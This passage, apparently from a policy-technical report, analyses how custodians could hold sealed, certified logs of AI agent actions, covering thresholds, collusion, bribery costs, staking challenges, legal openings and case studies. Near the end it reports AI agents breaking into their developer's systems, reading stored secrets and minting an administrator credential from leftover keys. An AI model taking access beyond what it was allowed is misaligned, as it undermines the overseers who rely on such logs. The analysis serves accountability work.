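With t = 3 and K = 5, the scheme tolerates two colluders whatever they try. With t = 4 and K = 7, it tolerates three colluders who try to read or withhold the log, but one custodian who refuses to sign, or one crashed server, blocks every certificate. With t = 4 and K = 4, it can still issue certificates when three custodians refuse to sign, but one colluder among the four signers can make the log unreadable.

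The numbers in each row add up to six, or N − 1, so more protection against one danger always means less against another. A designer who worries most about leaks and accepts occasional stoppages might reasonably choose t = 4 and K = 6. No setting meets all three conditions if only four of the seven custodians are honest.

The same limit appears in cryptography for similar reasons. Bruneau-Queyreix and colleagues survey protocols that guarantee every honest party a valid share even if the dealer cheats and messages arrive late. These protocols typically tolerate fewer than one third dishonest parties. (They call this "complete" secret sharing, which is unrelated to the completeness of a log.) When they ran seven such protocols, some that were fast with an honest dealer slowed sharply with a faulty one. Custodians of AI logs should probably accept a slower protocol that holds up against a bad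 dealer, since they have an hour between batches and reason to suspect the dealer.

Calypso needs only 2f + 1 trustees to tolerate f bad ones, so seven could tolerate three, which is more than the limit allows. But it also relies on a blockchain with its own validators, and in one common design at most f of 3f + 1 validators may misbehave. The trustees create their joint key in advance, so the sender can't leave anyone without a share, and the sealed data or a pointer to it goes on the blockchain. The custodians could adopt the joint key without the blockchain, but they would then have to prevent split views themselves. Preventing the developer from certifying two versions of the same hour requires a ≤ 2K − N − 1. Combined with the signing condition, this again gives 3a ≤ N − 1.

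If too few custodians sign, the developer can publish the encrypted batch without exposing the orders, a fallback that readable logs ruled out. It can also publish the shares, each encrypted to one custodian, in a form that any outsider can check. But nobody could delete the batch afterwards, and if t custodians colluded ten years later, anyone could read it.

### Keeping sealed records for years

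A tester can check that custodians still hold the data by requesting randomly chosen entries, each with a Merkle proof linking it to the certified root. If a custodian has lost a tenth of its entries, 30 requests will expose the loss about 96% of the time. Anyone can run this test without learning what the entries contain, because they are sealed. The tester should query all seven custodians at once and set a short deadline, because otherwise a custodian that has deleted its copy could fetch the answer from another. In a separate test, custodians can prove that they still hold their key shares without revealing the shares.

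Passing these tests doesn't show that a custodian will cooperate with a real request. Tas and Boneh observe that such proofs discourage members from discarding data, but a member can store everything and still refuse to release it. In their protocol, a client who gets no reply posts the request publicly, and the members must then answer in public or lose money. The investigator could at least post her request publicly, so that everyone can see who ignores it.

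Key shares bring a different risk because a thief has years to collect them. With t = 3, a thief could recover the key by stealing one share in 2027, another in 2029 and a third in 2031. The custodians can prevent this by refreshing their shares. In the toy example, they add a second line with height 0 at position 0 and a slope of, say, 3. The shares 17, 22 and 27 become 20, 28 and 36. The first and third new shares still give the key, because the line rises by 8 per step and 20 − 8 = 12. A thief who combines the first custodian's old share, 17, with the second custodian's new one, 28, gets 6 instead of 12. In practice, each custodian contributes a random curve so that nobody knows the total change.

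Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues suggest refreshing shares every month and replacing the joint key every year. Refreshing also lets trustees join or leave without re-encrypting the records. The yearly replacement is for cases where trustees fail to erase their old shares or someone has already stolen enough of them. It re-encrypts each record's key without revealing that key to any trustee. But a thief with enough old shares and a copy of the old sealed records could still read those records.

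Adversaries could also copy the sealed data now and wait until they can break its encryption, a threat that *Evaluating DV/CV-QKD Architectures for SAFE Long-Term Secure Storage* (2026) considers. In the SAFE system it examines, old and new shares cannot usefully be combined, even with unlimited computing power, provided that the storage nodes delete the old ones. The same is true of the shares in the custodians' scheme, but a thief could attack the encrypted batch directly. Public-key encryption is the most vulnerable part, because large quantum computers could break the common methods. *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing* (2025) bases its shares on lattice problems, which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers, and lets outsiders check the shares while they remain encrypted.

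### A fresh key for each period

If one key protects every batch of logs, leaking it exposes them all. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large a penalty would deter committee members from selling their ability to decrypt. Its main case is a committee that keeps blockchain transactions secret until their order is fixed, where a trader would pay to see them early. If each of T rounds is worth one unit to the sellers, the penalty must be T when the key never changes, but only 1 when each round has its own key. In one example, the first period is worth $50,000 and each later period counts for 5% less than the one before. The penalty must then be $1 million for a permanent key, about $185,000 for a key that lasts four periods, and $50,000 for a key that lasts one.

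Fresh keys would help an archive of AI logs less than these figures suggest. The secrets in the main case become public after each round, so only future rounds are worth selling. Lin and colleagues note that when data is never released, as with individual ballots, a leak of a reused key also exposes past records, so their figures are too low for such data. Changing keys doesn't fully solve this for an archive, because by 2031 the custodians would hold shares of every monthly key since the scheme began, and any t of them could sell the whole set at once.

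With monthly keys, a key that an investigator mishandled would still open only one month's records. Monthly keys would also protect later records if the custodians expelled the leakers promptly. To protect older records, the scheme could appoint a partly different committee each year, so that no group of t custodians held shares for every year. Each committee would then have to stay reachable for as long as its records mattered.

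### When the law requires deletion

Privacy law limits how long anyone may keep personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. Encrypting the logs doesn't remove the conflict with these rules, because the custodians exist so that somebody can read the data later.

OpenAI faced a version of this conflict in the copyright case over ChatGPT, when a May 2025 court order required it to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) says the judge's orders illustrate the tension between transparency and data privacy. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025)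 records the parties' later agreement to end the continuing duty. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the duty ended on 26 September and that OpenAI no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also says the newspaper still wanted OpenAI to keep other data from April to September. For about four months, people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit could not rely on the normal deletion schedule. The Justice Department's new questions about zero data retention may add to the pressure on companies to keep data.

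Splitting the key makes deletion easier in one respect. If the developer dealt separate shares for a batch, N − t + 1 custodians can make it unreadable by erasing their shares, which leaves fewer than t. With t = 3, five of the seven have to erase their shares, and the other two can't read the batch even if they secretly keep theirs. But nobody can prove that a custodian has erased a share. With one joint key, each share serves every batch, so the custodians would have to erase the sealed batch itself and refuse to decrypt any copy that turned up later.

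Erasing one customer's data from a sealed batch is harder, because the custodians can't see which entries concern her. The developer's system would have to seal each customer's entries under a separate key and label them with a code number. The hashes could remain, so the rest of the log would still verify. But a developer that controlled the codes could pass off the filter's warning as personal data and ask the custodians to erase it. The custodians should carry out a request only after a waiting period, and only if nobody has reported an incident involving that session. Somebody other than the developer would have to decide when an incident was closed.

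### Who may order an opening

Li and colleagues set out who may start an opening in their financial scheme, on what grounds, and how much they may see. A suspicious transaction report gets the financial intelligence unit a minimal record without the user's identity. Police and prosecutors can learn the identity, but only with a judicial warrant. A similar set of rules for AI logs might look like this:

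| Who asks | What they must show | What the custodians open |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer | That the entries come from its own sessions | Commands, results and filter verdicts from those sessions |
| A safety regulator | A reported incident | The same, with customers' names and orders still sealed |
| Police or prosecutors | A judge's warrant | The entries named in the warrant, including identities |
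| A party to a lawsuit | A court order | The entries or sample that the court specifies |
| A foreign authority | Approval from a domestic court or regulator | What a domestic authority could obtain |

The table omits the developer because it should have no veto. The developer could object before a log is opened, for instance to protect a trade secret, and a court or an agreed arbitrator would decide. It could also ask for a log to be opened if it had lost its own copy and needed the log to defend itself.

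Cryptography can't enforce these rules. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not check whether a legal ground exists, and that any t regulators can decrypt a record with or without a warrant. They rely on institutional procedures and on a log of every opening, which they call an "audit of audits". Calypso makes logging a condition of access. A reader must first put her request on the blockchain, which checks it against the access rules, and the trustees release their shares only after seeing it there. If fewer than t trustees are dishonest, nobody can open a record without leaving a trace, because at least one honest trustee has to take part. In tests with 4 to 256 trustees, a read request took between 10 and 150 seconds, which is fast enough for an investigation.

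### How much to open

The retailer's investigator may need only three entries out of thousands. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor looking into three events receives three keys and can't work out the others. But all the keys in a batch derive from one batch key, and an auditor who obtains that key, by subpoena for example, can read the whole batch. The researchers say their method suits a cooperative audit rather than compelled disclosure. Custodians who held shares of the batch key would have the same problem, since they could only open the whole batch. The developer could avoid this by encrypting each entry's key separately to the custodians' joint public key.

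TRUST goes further by splitting the trace among several auditors. Each receives the keys to her assigned steps and the steps immediately before them, so no single auditor can reconstruct the whole trace. This protects trade secrets well, but an investigator explaining why the agent deleted the database would probably need to read all of it.

Requests for logs also tend to grow. In the copyright case, the plaintiffs accepted the sample of 20 million conversations but said they would keep asking for more, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that a court upheld the orders for that sample, drawn from the tens of billions of logs OpenAI keeps, in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports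 that two months later the magistrate judge told OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts.

Each enlargement may well have been justified. The retailer's investigator could also have a good reason for one, if the three entries showed that somebody had changed the filter's setting a week earlier. Custodians should treat each enlargement as a new request with its own grounds and its own entry in the log of openings.

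Separate keys can't always settle how much of a log to disclose. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the judge wanted narrow redactions instead of a blanket seal, and somebody has to read a conversation to decide which lines amount to weapons guidance. The custodians could open such entries to a judge or a cleared expert, who would pass on a redacted version. The redacted text wouldn't match the original hash, so the judge or expert would have to sign it.

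### Misuse by governments and custodians

A government that can compel t custodians can read any log and may forbid them to tell anyone. With t = 3, no more than two custodians should therefore answer to the same government, so seven custodians need at least four countries. With K = 5, the same rule prevents one government from blocking an opening by ordering its custodians to refuse. A custodian's country is the one whose government it has to obey, so an American company with servers in Switzerland should probably count as American. Allied governments might also act together, so four countries may offer less protection than four independent governments would.

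The log of openings helps against excessive use of lawful powers. It could disclose each opening immediately and name the authority and the case later, when publicity would no longer harm the investigation. The public would at least know if the number of openings rose from five a year to five thousand.

The scheme keeps logs secret when up to t − 1 custodians collude, and relies on punishment to deter larger groups from leaking them. Lin and colleagues mention techniques that can trace a leaked decryption tool to a member who helped make it. In their example, a 40% chance of tracing the leak and a $500,000 fine give an expected penalty of $200,000. That would deter the sale of a key that lasts four periods, but it is only a fifth of the penalty needed to deter the sale of a permanent key. The calculation assumes that every successful leak becomes public and that the leakers lose their place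 on the committee. Custodians who secretly gave their shares to an intelligence service might never be exposed or removed.

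## Collusion between custodians and the developer

A developer does not need the custodians' help if it can drop the filter's warning from the 3:00 batch unnoticed. But numbered entries or the retailer's own records may expose the omission. The developer may then prefer a complete log that nobody can obtain, which requires custodians to collude. It can recruit them before or after they sign, but it usually needs fewer of them if it recruits them before.

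### Before and after the signatures

To collude before signing, the developer sends the batch only to colluding custodians. They sign for it and the certificate looks normal, but no honest custodian has a copy. The developer needs K signatures, so if it already controls d seats, it has to recruit K − d other custodians.

Once the custodians have signed, they hold the log. If each has a readable copy, the log stays hidden only if all N refuse to release it, so a developer that controls d custodians must recruit the other N − d.

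With seven custodians, K = 4 and three developer seats, the developer needs one outsider before signing and four afterwards.

| Developer seats (d) | Outsiders needed before signing, K = 4 | Outsiders needed before signing, K = 6 | Outsiders needed after signing, either K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

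The drawback of K = 6 is that a developer with two seats can block every certificate on its own.

The last column assumes that all seven custodians received the batch. With K = 4, the developer's system could send it only to the three developer seats and one honest outsider. Their four signatures would make a valid certificate, and the developer would later need to persuade only that outsider. Custodians can prevent this by forwarding each batch to one another before they sign, so that one honest recipient is enough to give everyone a copy.

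Sealing the logs makes them easier to withhold. If opening a log requires key shares from t of the N custodians, N − t + 1 refusals keep it closed. With N = 7 and t = 4, four refusals are enough, so a developer with three seats again needs only one outside custodian to refuse with it.

Before signing, the developer has only 46 minutes in the middle of the night to reach a custodian, so it would probably need a standing arrangement with one that signs without asking for the data. After signing, it has a week or more and knows exactly which log it wants to hide. But a false certificate is easier to notice than collusion after signing. If certificates are public, three honest custodians will see by morning that the other four signed for a batch the three never received. With K = 6, there might be only one honest custodian to notice.

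### What independence is worth

Suppose the developer holds none of the seven seats and each custodian independently has a one-in-ten chance of being corrupt. There are 35 ways to choose four custodians from seven, so the chance that exactly four are corrupt is 35 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9³, or about 0.26%. Adding the chances for five, six and seven brings the risk of a false certificate with K = 4 to about 0.27%. With K = 6, the risk is about 6 in a million.

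Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a shared motive leads four particular custodians to collude. With K = 4, the risk is then at least 5%, about 18 times the figure that assumed independence. With K = 6, the developer would still need two of the other three custodians, so the risk is about 0.14%, which is far below 5% but more than 200 times the corresponding figure under independence. The higher threshold is still worth having, but multiplying small probabilities as if custodians acted independently badly overstates its benefit.

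Custodians might share a major donor, a government or an insurer, and rival developers serving as custodians may all prefer silence about incidents. Custodians can also share a weakness without any motive to collude. Tas and Boneh point out that committee members can save money by paying for one central store, such as a cloud provider, and answering every request from it. If that store loses the data, every member loses it. Cryptographic methods can force each member to keep a different version, but they take a lot of computing power.

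Developer seats raise the risk even when everyone else is independent. Suppose the developer has three seats and each of the four outsiders has a 10% chance of being corrupt. With K = 4, the developer needs only one corrupt outsider to produce a false certificate, and the chance that there is at least one is 34%. With K = 6, it needs three, and the chance falls to 0.37%. The chance that all four outsiders would refuse to release readable copies is 0.01%.

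*DA Trap*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that a member who is merely offline also helps anyone trying to withhold data, so designers should count only members who are both honest and online. The post also shows how the risk grows over many blocks, using an example in which 100 nodes hold each block, 20 of them are always honest and online, and 50 nodes chosen at random must sign. For any one block, the chance that all 50 come from the other 80 is less than one in ten million. But with a new block every 15 seconds, the chance that this happens at least once in three years is 42%. With 200 nodes in the same proportions, the three-year chance falls to about 4 in 100 million.

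The same seven custodians serve every hour, and the retailer's developer did not choose when its agent would delete the database. But a developer planning something it wanted to hide, such as a forbidden experiment, could wait for a night when the honest custodians' servers were down.

### Why a refusal is hard to prove

Suppose the investigator asks a custodian for the log, gets no reply and announces that the custodian is withholding evidence. An hour later the custodian sends the log and says it never received her first request. Feist (2019) explains in *Primer on data availability checks* why an outsider cannot settle such a dispute. Nobody can prove that data is unavailable, and data that went missing because of a bad connection may reappear. Someone who checks after the alarm and finds the data cannot tell whether the alarm was false or prompted the holder to release the data. Punishing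 either side would therefore be unfair, but without punishment anyone can swamp the system with false alarms.

Feist proposes that users test availability themselves with random requests, and a tester could check what the custodians have stored in much the same way. But random requests would probably miss a gap as small as the filter's one-line warning. An erasure code deals with this by adding extra pieces calculated from the data, so that, for example, any half of the pieces can rebuild the whole. To hide one line, a custodian then has to withhold more than half of the pieces, which random requests would soon reveal. Even then, as Tas and Boneh point out, a compromised committee can ignore the requests.

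In the white paper for its EIGEN token, the blockchain company Eigen Labs sorts faults by who can establish them. Software can prove some faults from the record alone, such as signing two conflicting blocks. Reasonable observers can agree that somebody withheld data, but only if they were watching at the time. If members secretly combine their shares to read a user's secret, the user may know, but outsiders cannot tell whether the members or the user is lying. Custodians could commit all three kinds of fault. Nobody could prove that they refused to answer the investigator unless other people had followed her request as it happened.

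The custodians could vote on who was at fault, but Eigen Labs warns that a dishonest majority could then punish an honest minority. If four custodians had hidden the log, they could vote that the other three had lost it. EigenDA's *security FAQs* describe another approach for a data availability service that uses the EIGEN token. When community members detect withholding, they move to a new version of the token without the offenders' stake. This requires a large community that can see the fault, but very few people would have the right to see the retailer's log.

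### Turning silence into a provable fault

Tas and Boneh's public challenge avoids having to prove what happened in the past. It creates a new duty with a deadline, and anyone can check who met it. Each member first deposits a stake in a contract on Ethereum. For the retailer's log, the protocol would then run like this:

1. The investigator sends her query to all seven custodians. If enough of them reply, she has the log and the process ends.
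2. If they do not, she posts the query to the contract as a public challenge and pays a fee, which discourages frivolous requests.
3. The custodians have until a deadline to post their replies to the contract, which checks them against the certified hash.
4. The contract takes some or all of the stake of every custodian that has not replied.

How much a silent member loses depends on whether enough others reply. If too few reply to recover the data, the silent member loses its whole stake. Part of the stake compensates the requester, and the contract destroys the rest. If enough reply, the silent member loses only slightly more than a reply would have cost it, so a crashed server does not ruin an honest member. If the penalty were smaller than the cost of replying, each member might leave the work to the others when several replies are necessary, and too few would reply.

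A custodian can still stall the investigator until the public deadline and lose almost nothing, but people no longer have to decide whether the delay was deliberate or caused by a bad connection.

For AI logs, this protocol should be changed so that the contract takes stakes only from custodians who signed the certificate. Tas and Boneh assume that every member can answer. But if four custodians certified a batch that the three honest ones never received, those three would have nothing to post and would lose their stakes too.

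Capretto and colleagues describe a related design in which members put stakes on particular batches. Even if every member is dishonest, one honest challenger can force them to reveal a batch or have it discarded. The members pay into a common fund that covers the cost of posting replies, so a member who replies is no worse off than those who stay silent. But discarding the 3:00 log would not bring back the retailer's orders, and the developer might be quite happy to have the log discarded.

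### The price of a failed request

Suppose a briber already controls f of the N members and the investigator needs k replies. (This k corresponds to the opening threshold t, so it is 1 for readable copies, and is unrelated to the signing threshold K.) Her request fails only if at most k − 1 of the other N − f members reply, so at least N − f − k + 1 of them must stay silent. Each silent member would lose its stake, pₛ, but save p_w, the cost of preparing and posting a reply. The briber has to cover the difference, so guaranteeing that the request fails costs (N − f − k + 1)(pₛ − p_w).

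A briber with a smaller budget, p₀, can buy a chance of failure. It pays the same members in advance, and they agree to stay silent together only if a shared random draw comes out a certain way. Tas and Boneh prove that, for members who care only about their expected profit, the probability of failure is at most

q* = p₀ / ((N − f − k + 1)(pₛ − p_w))

They also prove that no other contract meeting their conditions, such as treating members alike and paying them no rewards, can guarantee a lower figure.

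In the paper's numerical example, 300,000 members each stake 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency, and a reply costs about 0.02 ETH. A third of the members are corrupt and replies from a third are enough to answer a query, so about 100,000 others have to stay silent for it to fail. A briber would pay 3,197.9 ETH, or $3.9 million at the price in July 2022, for a 0.1% chance of failure. Certain failure would cost a thousand times as much. Members who dislike risk may demand more, and the briber has to pay again for each new query. Repeating the same query ten times reduces the chance of failure at most tenfold, because the bribed members can agree to stay silent every time.

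A committee of seven is much cheaper to bribe. Suppose three custodians are corrupt, each custodian has staked $10 million, and posting a reply costs next to nothing. If one reply is enough, the developer must bribe 7 − 3 − 1 + 1 = 4 others to stay silent, so guaranteeing failure costs $40 million. If four replies are needed, the developer must bribe only 7 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 1 other, which costs $10 million. For $1 million, the developer could buy a 2.5% chance of failure in the first case and a 10% chance in the second.

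These figures leave out the stakes of the three corrupt custodians, which the contract also takes. If the developer had put up the stakes for its own three seats, hiding the log would cost it $70 million when one reply is enough and $40 million when four are needed.

The formula covers refusals after signing. To get a false certificate, the developer has to recruit K − d outsiders, each of whom also risks $10 million. With three developer seats, the prices compare as follows:

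| What the developer arranges | Outsiders to bribe | Total bribes |
|---|---|---|
| False certificate, K = 4 | 1 | $10 million |
| False certificate, K = 6 | 3 | $30 million |
| Refusal, one readable copy is enough | 4 | $40 million |
| Refusal, four key shares needed | 1 | $10 million |

The developer would presumably choose the cheapest method, so raising K to 6 does little good if opening a log takes four shares. Lowering the opening threshold to three would raise the price of buying a refusal to $20 million, but it would also make the logs somewhat less secret. A thief with stolen signing keys, as in the StarkEx ransom attack, could obtain a false certificate without paying any bribes.

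The prices for false certificates are probably too high, because a custodian that signs one loses its stake only if somebody requests that log. If one false certificate in five led to a request, a custodian with $10 million at stake might accept a bribe of just over $2 million. Signing blindly for a year also raises the problem Lin and colleagues found with reused keys, because one arrangement covers thousands of batches and the custodian can lose its stake only once.

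Bribery also requires some trust, because the developer could refuse to pay, or the custodian could take the money and answer anyway. Tas and Boneh suggest that a trusted third party could hold the money, or that the briber could stop all future payments to a member that broke its promise. The second method suits a developer and its custodians fairly well, since they would deal with each other for years.

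### When the log is worth more than the stakes

L2BEAT rates a committee's economic security green only if the members stand to lose more than the total value they secure, and yellow if their stakes are worth at least a third of that value. Some committees have no stakes. L2BEAT's *L3X DAC* describes one whose members are not publicly known and have no assets on the chain to lose for withholding data, although the committee secures only about $5,000.

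Anyone can add up the coins at risk on a blockchain, but estimating what it would be worth to hide a log requires knowing what is in it, and the developer will often be the first to know. If a developer worth $500 billion expected a log to reduce its value by 1%, hiding it would be worth $5 billion. Bribing four outside custodians would cost that much only if each had staked $1.25 billion.

Even stakes of $10 million would be a serious burden. Seven of them would tie up $70 million for as long as the logs matter, and if that money could earn 5% elsewhere, the custodians would together forgo $3.5 million a year. Most universities and charities probably could not take part. Banks, insurers and large technology companies could, but they are more likely to do business with the developer.

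L2BEAT accepts reputation as a partial substitute for stakes, and notes that some members may refuse a bribe of any size. The formula leaves them out because it assumes that every member has a price. One such custodian is enough to defeat a bribe if each holds a readable copy of the log, but four are needed if decrypting it takes four key shares. The choice of custodians may therefore protect the log better than any stake they could afford.

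Lawmakers could also reduce what the developer gains from hiding a log by requiring courts to presume that a missing certified log would have shown the developer to be at fault. That would remove much of the benefit in an ordinary dispute over a deleted database. It would work less well if the log showed something worse than the court was likely to presume.

### Buying off the requester

No stake is at risk until somebody posts a challenge. Tas and Boneh show that the protocol can fail if a briber offers the requester more than her compensation minus the fee. She then gains more by not posting a challenge, and the members can stay silent without losing their stakes. If the compensation were $1 million and the fee $10,000, a bribe slightly above $990,000 could be enough even if the members had staked $70 million. Their design also keeps the compensation below one member's stake, so when replies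 cost almost nothing to post, the requester is cheaper to bribe than even one member.

The developer might be able to get the retailer to withdraw its request lawfully, by making withdrawal a condition of a settlement. The scheme should therefore let several parties, such as the retailer, its insurer and a safety regulator, issue a challenge. A regulator would be the hardest to buy off, since it has no claim of its own to settle.

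### Answering in public without publishing the log

Anyone can read a reply posted to a public contract, so replying there would expose the orders of the retailer's customers. Capretto and colleagues describe a private method in which a member encrypts the batch and sends it directly to the requester, with a zero-knowledge proof that shows the file contains the right data without revealing it. The requester then sets up a payment that the member can collect only by publishing the decryption key. Outsiders can see the key but can't use it to read the batch, because they never receive the encrypted file. However, this method doesn't penalize members who stay silent, and the requester then has to fall back on a challenge that makes the batch public.

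Custodians of sealed logs could answer in public more safely if each posted its key share, encrypted so that only the investigator could read it, with a proof that the share is correct. Anyone could then check which custodians had replied by the deadline, but only the investigator could open the log. She would also need the sealed batch. If no custodian sent it to her, the contract could require them to post it too, although nobody could delete it afterwards.

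A custodian may also have a good reason to refuse, such as the investigator having no right to that particular log. Software cannot assess whether a warrant is justified, but it can check a digital signature, so the deadline should start only once a court or regulator has digitally signed an order to open the log. Custodians who object should take their case to whoever signed the order.

### Rewards for reporting collusion

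Custodians might be less willing to collude if each of them could profit by betraying the others. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) describes such a scheme for groups that share a key. In one example, the group jointly produces the signature that determines a lottery's winning ticket. If enough members secretly produce it while tickets are still on sale, they can buy the winning ticket. But any of them can send the signature to an escrow service that holds everyone's deposits, and receiving it early proves to the service that members colluded. The informer then gains several deposits, and everyone else loses theirs.

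Suppose seven custodians have each deposited $10 million and four shares open a log. A conspirator who proved that the others had opened a log illegally would gain $30 million. If the log is worth less than $10 million to the conspirators, Yakira and colleagues' proof implies that two parties will collude only if each has deposited at least $20 million, the amount for two seats. A developer with three seats could not rely on an outsider with one seat, because the outsider would earn more by informing.

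The developer has a way around this. Yakira and colleagues note that one conspirator can win the other's trust by depositing extra money in a side contract that destroys the deposit if anyone informs. An ordinary custodian might not have the money, but the developer could lend it.

Innocent custodians lose their deposits too, because the evidence does not show who colluded. In Shamir's scheme, any group large enough to recover the key can also calculate everyone else's share. In the earlier example with three holders, the holders of 17 and 22 could calculate that the third share was 27 and present it as proof that the third holder colluded. Yakira and colleagues therefore do not allow anyone to use a member's share as evidence against that member. A university custodian could lose $10 million because four others leaked a log, so it might sensibly decline to join.

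Their scheme also works much better against leaks than against withholding, because an illegally opened log is itself evidence, while a refusal to open one leaves nothing comparable. A conspirator with a readable copy could release it, but Tas and Boneh's contract pays nothing for answering a request. If it did, custodians might ignore private requests to get paid for answering publicly. A custodian could instead report a message offering a bribe, but a person would have to decide whether it was genuine.

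That makes false accusations a serious problem, since a custodian might forge an offer to collect the reward or to damage a rival. Yakira and colleagues' escrow service takes the accuser's deposit if the evidence fails. That rule is reasonable when software can check the evidence, but when people have to judge it, the rule would deter honest accusers whose proof is incomplete.

Investigating every report may be too expensive. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a model of reporting in Britain's health service, assumes that it is. Suppose an inquiry into a custodian's report costs $200,000 and exposing a real case of collusion is worth $1 million. Investigating every report then pays only if more than one in five is genuine, and each malicious report lowers that share. In the model, genuine reports tend to attract more support from others than vexatious ones do, which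 helps investigators choose which to pursue. Support from other custodians would be a weak sign that a report is genuine, because a developer would approach custodians separately, and the others might know nothing about a genuine offer.

The scheme could keep an accusation secret until a second custodian made one too, which would protect a lone accuser from retaliation. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) considers a similar rule for two potential accusers and warns that they could then accuse without fear of punishment, so the problem would become false accusations instead of missed offences. With a reward of $30 million to share, two dishonest custodians would have a strong reason to make false accusations.

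A smaller reward, paid only after an inquiry confirms the offer, would attract fewer made-up reports. It would probably work best against false certificates, because the developer has to approach an outsider before anyone has signed. If that person reports the offer, the other custodians can demand the batch while the developer still has it.

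## When the custodians are AI developers

AI developers would be convenient custodians because they already have data centres, security staff and people who can read an agent's log. A university might have to hire people first. The retailer's developer could run all seven custodians itself, serve alongside outsiders, or leave its logs with its competitors. The certificate would prove something different in each case, even though it would look much the same.

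### One developer runs every custodian

Suppose the developer appoints seven of its own departments as custodians and gives each a server and a signing key. All seven sign for the 3:00 batch. The certificate proves that the developer committed to a batch with that root, but a single signature would prove the same thing. The chief executive can hide the log with one instruction to all seven departments.

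Few companies would advertise such a committee, and outsiders may not recognise one. Multichain ran a bridge, a service that moves coins between blockchains, and split control among several servers, or nodes, that had to sign together. A customer that later sued the company said that the user agreement promised nodes "incapable of one-person control", according to the Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024). In May 2023 Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive. The node operators told his team that they had lost access to the servers. The servers ran under his personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to, according to a company statement quoted in Crowdfund Insider's *Multichain Halts Operations as CEO Zhaojun’s Sister Now Detained by Chinese Authorities* (2023).

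Multichain did not take part in the case, so the court took most of its facts from the customer. But the company's own statement is enough to show that the number of nodes that had to sign made no difference once all of them depended on one person's account. If the seven AI custodians rented their servers through the developer's cloud account, the investigator would be in the same position whatever K and t were. To find out how many independent custodians there are, an auditor should count the people who can log in to the machines or shut them down.

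A company that keeps its own records can also lose track of them. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a fatal crash in Florida in April 2019, in which the driver was using Tesla's Autopilot. After the crash, the car's computer packed its data into a file called a snapshot and sent it to Tesla. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its indexes, found no entry for the car's computer or the trip, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

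In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. That autumn their experts recovered the whole snapshot and evidence that the car had transmitted it. The file had been on Tesla's servers all along, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). The judge found Tesla negligent but found too little evidence that it had deliberately withheld the file, and she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report testimony that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. Tesla's lawyer told them the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper.

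Whichever explanation is right, the plaintiffs spent about 17 months trying to get a file that Tesla had received on the night of the crash. A published certificate would have helped them even if only Tesla had signed it, because Tesla could not then have concluded that the file never arrived. But it would not have given them the file, which they got from a copy in police storage. That copy survived partly by luck, since the car had marked it for deletion once the upload succeeded. The retailer's investigator has no device like the car from which to recover a copy, because the agent ran on the developer's own servers.

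Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the Hugging Face breach, and about incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed afterwards, only because the companies chose to reveal them. This slightly overstates the first case, since they also note that Hugging Face's own staff noticed suspicious activity. But when an incident stays inside a developer's network, nobody outside the company is in a position to notice it.

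The same breach points to another danger in keeping every custodian at one company. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems and were able to read 956 stored secrets. In a separate test, another internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. If a developer kept all seven custodians' keys on its own network, an agent might be able to sign for its own log.

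### A developer among outsiders

If the developer holds d of the seats, a certificate with K signatures proves that at least K − d outsiders signed. If the copies are readable, the developer can hide the log only with the help of every outsider who has a copy. But this assumes that d counts every seat the developer controls.

Ronin is a blockchain built by the games company Sky Mavis. In early 2022, moving coins out through its bridge required signatures from five of nine validators, and Sky Mavis ran four of them. Ronin's *Back to Building* traces the company's access to a fifth to November 2021, when a surge of users overloaded its systems and it asked the Axie DAO, which ran one of the other validators, for help. The DAO let Sky Mavis sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. When hackers broke into Sky Mavis in March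 2022, they took over its four validators and used the old permission to get the fifth signature.

Sky Mavis was the victim here, but a dishonest company could have used the same permission to forge withdrawals. On paper, K was 5 and d was 4, so a forged withdrawal needed one outsider, but the permission raised d to 5 in practice. Something similar could easily happen to the seven custodians. One might fall behind during the Christmas rush and let the developer's server sign for it until January, and by March both sides might have forgotten to end the arrangement. Every certificate issued in the meantime would look normal. Such permissions should expire automatically, and each custodian should keep its signing key on hardware that only its own staff can use.

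Ronin's low threshold had an ordinary explanation too. The *Community Alert* (2022) says that Sky Mavis chose a threshold of five out of nine validators because some had trouble keeping up with the chain. After the attack, it raised the threshold to eight. The five compromised validators would have been three short of that. But any two validators could then block a withdrawal by refusing to sign, so a company with four validators could have blocked every withdrawal.

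The theft also went unnoticed for six days, until a user complained that a withdrawal had failed. A missing AI log would take longer to notice.

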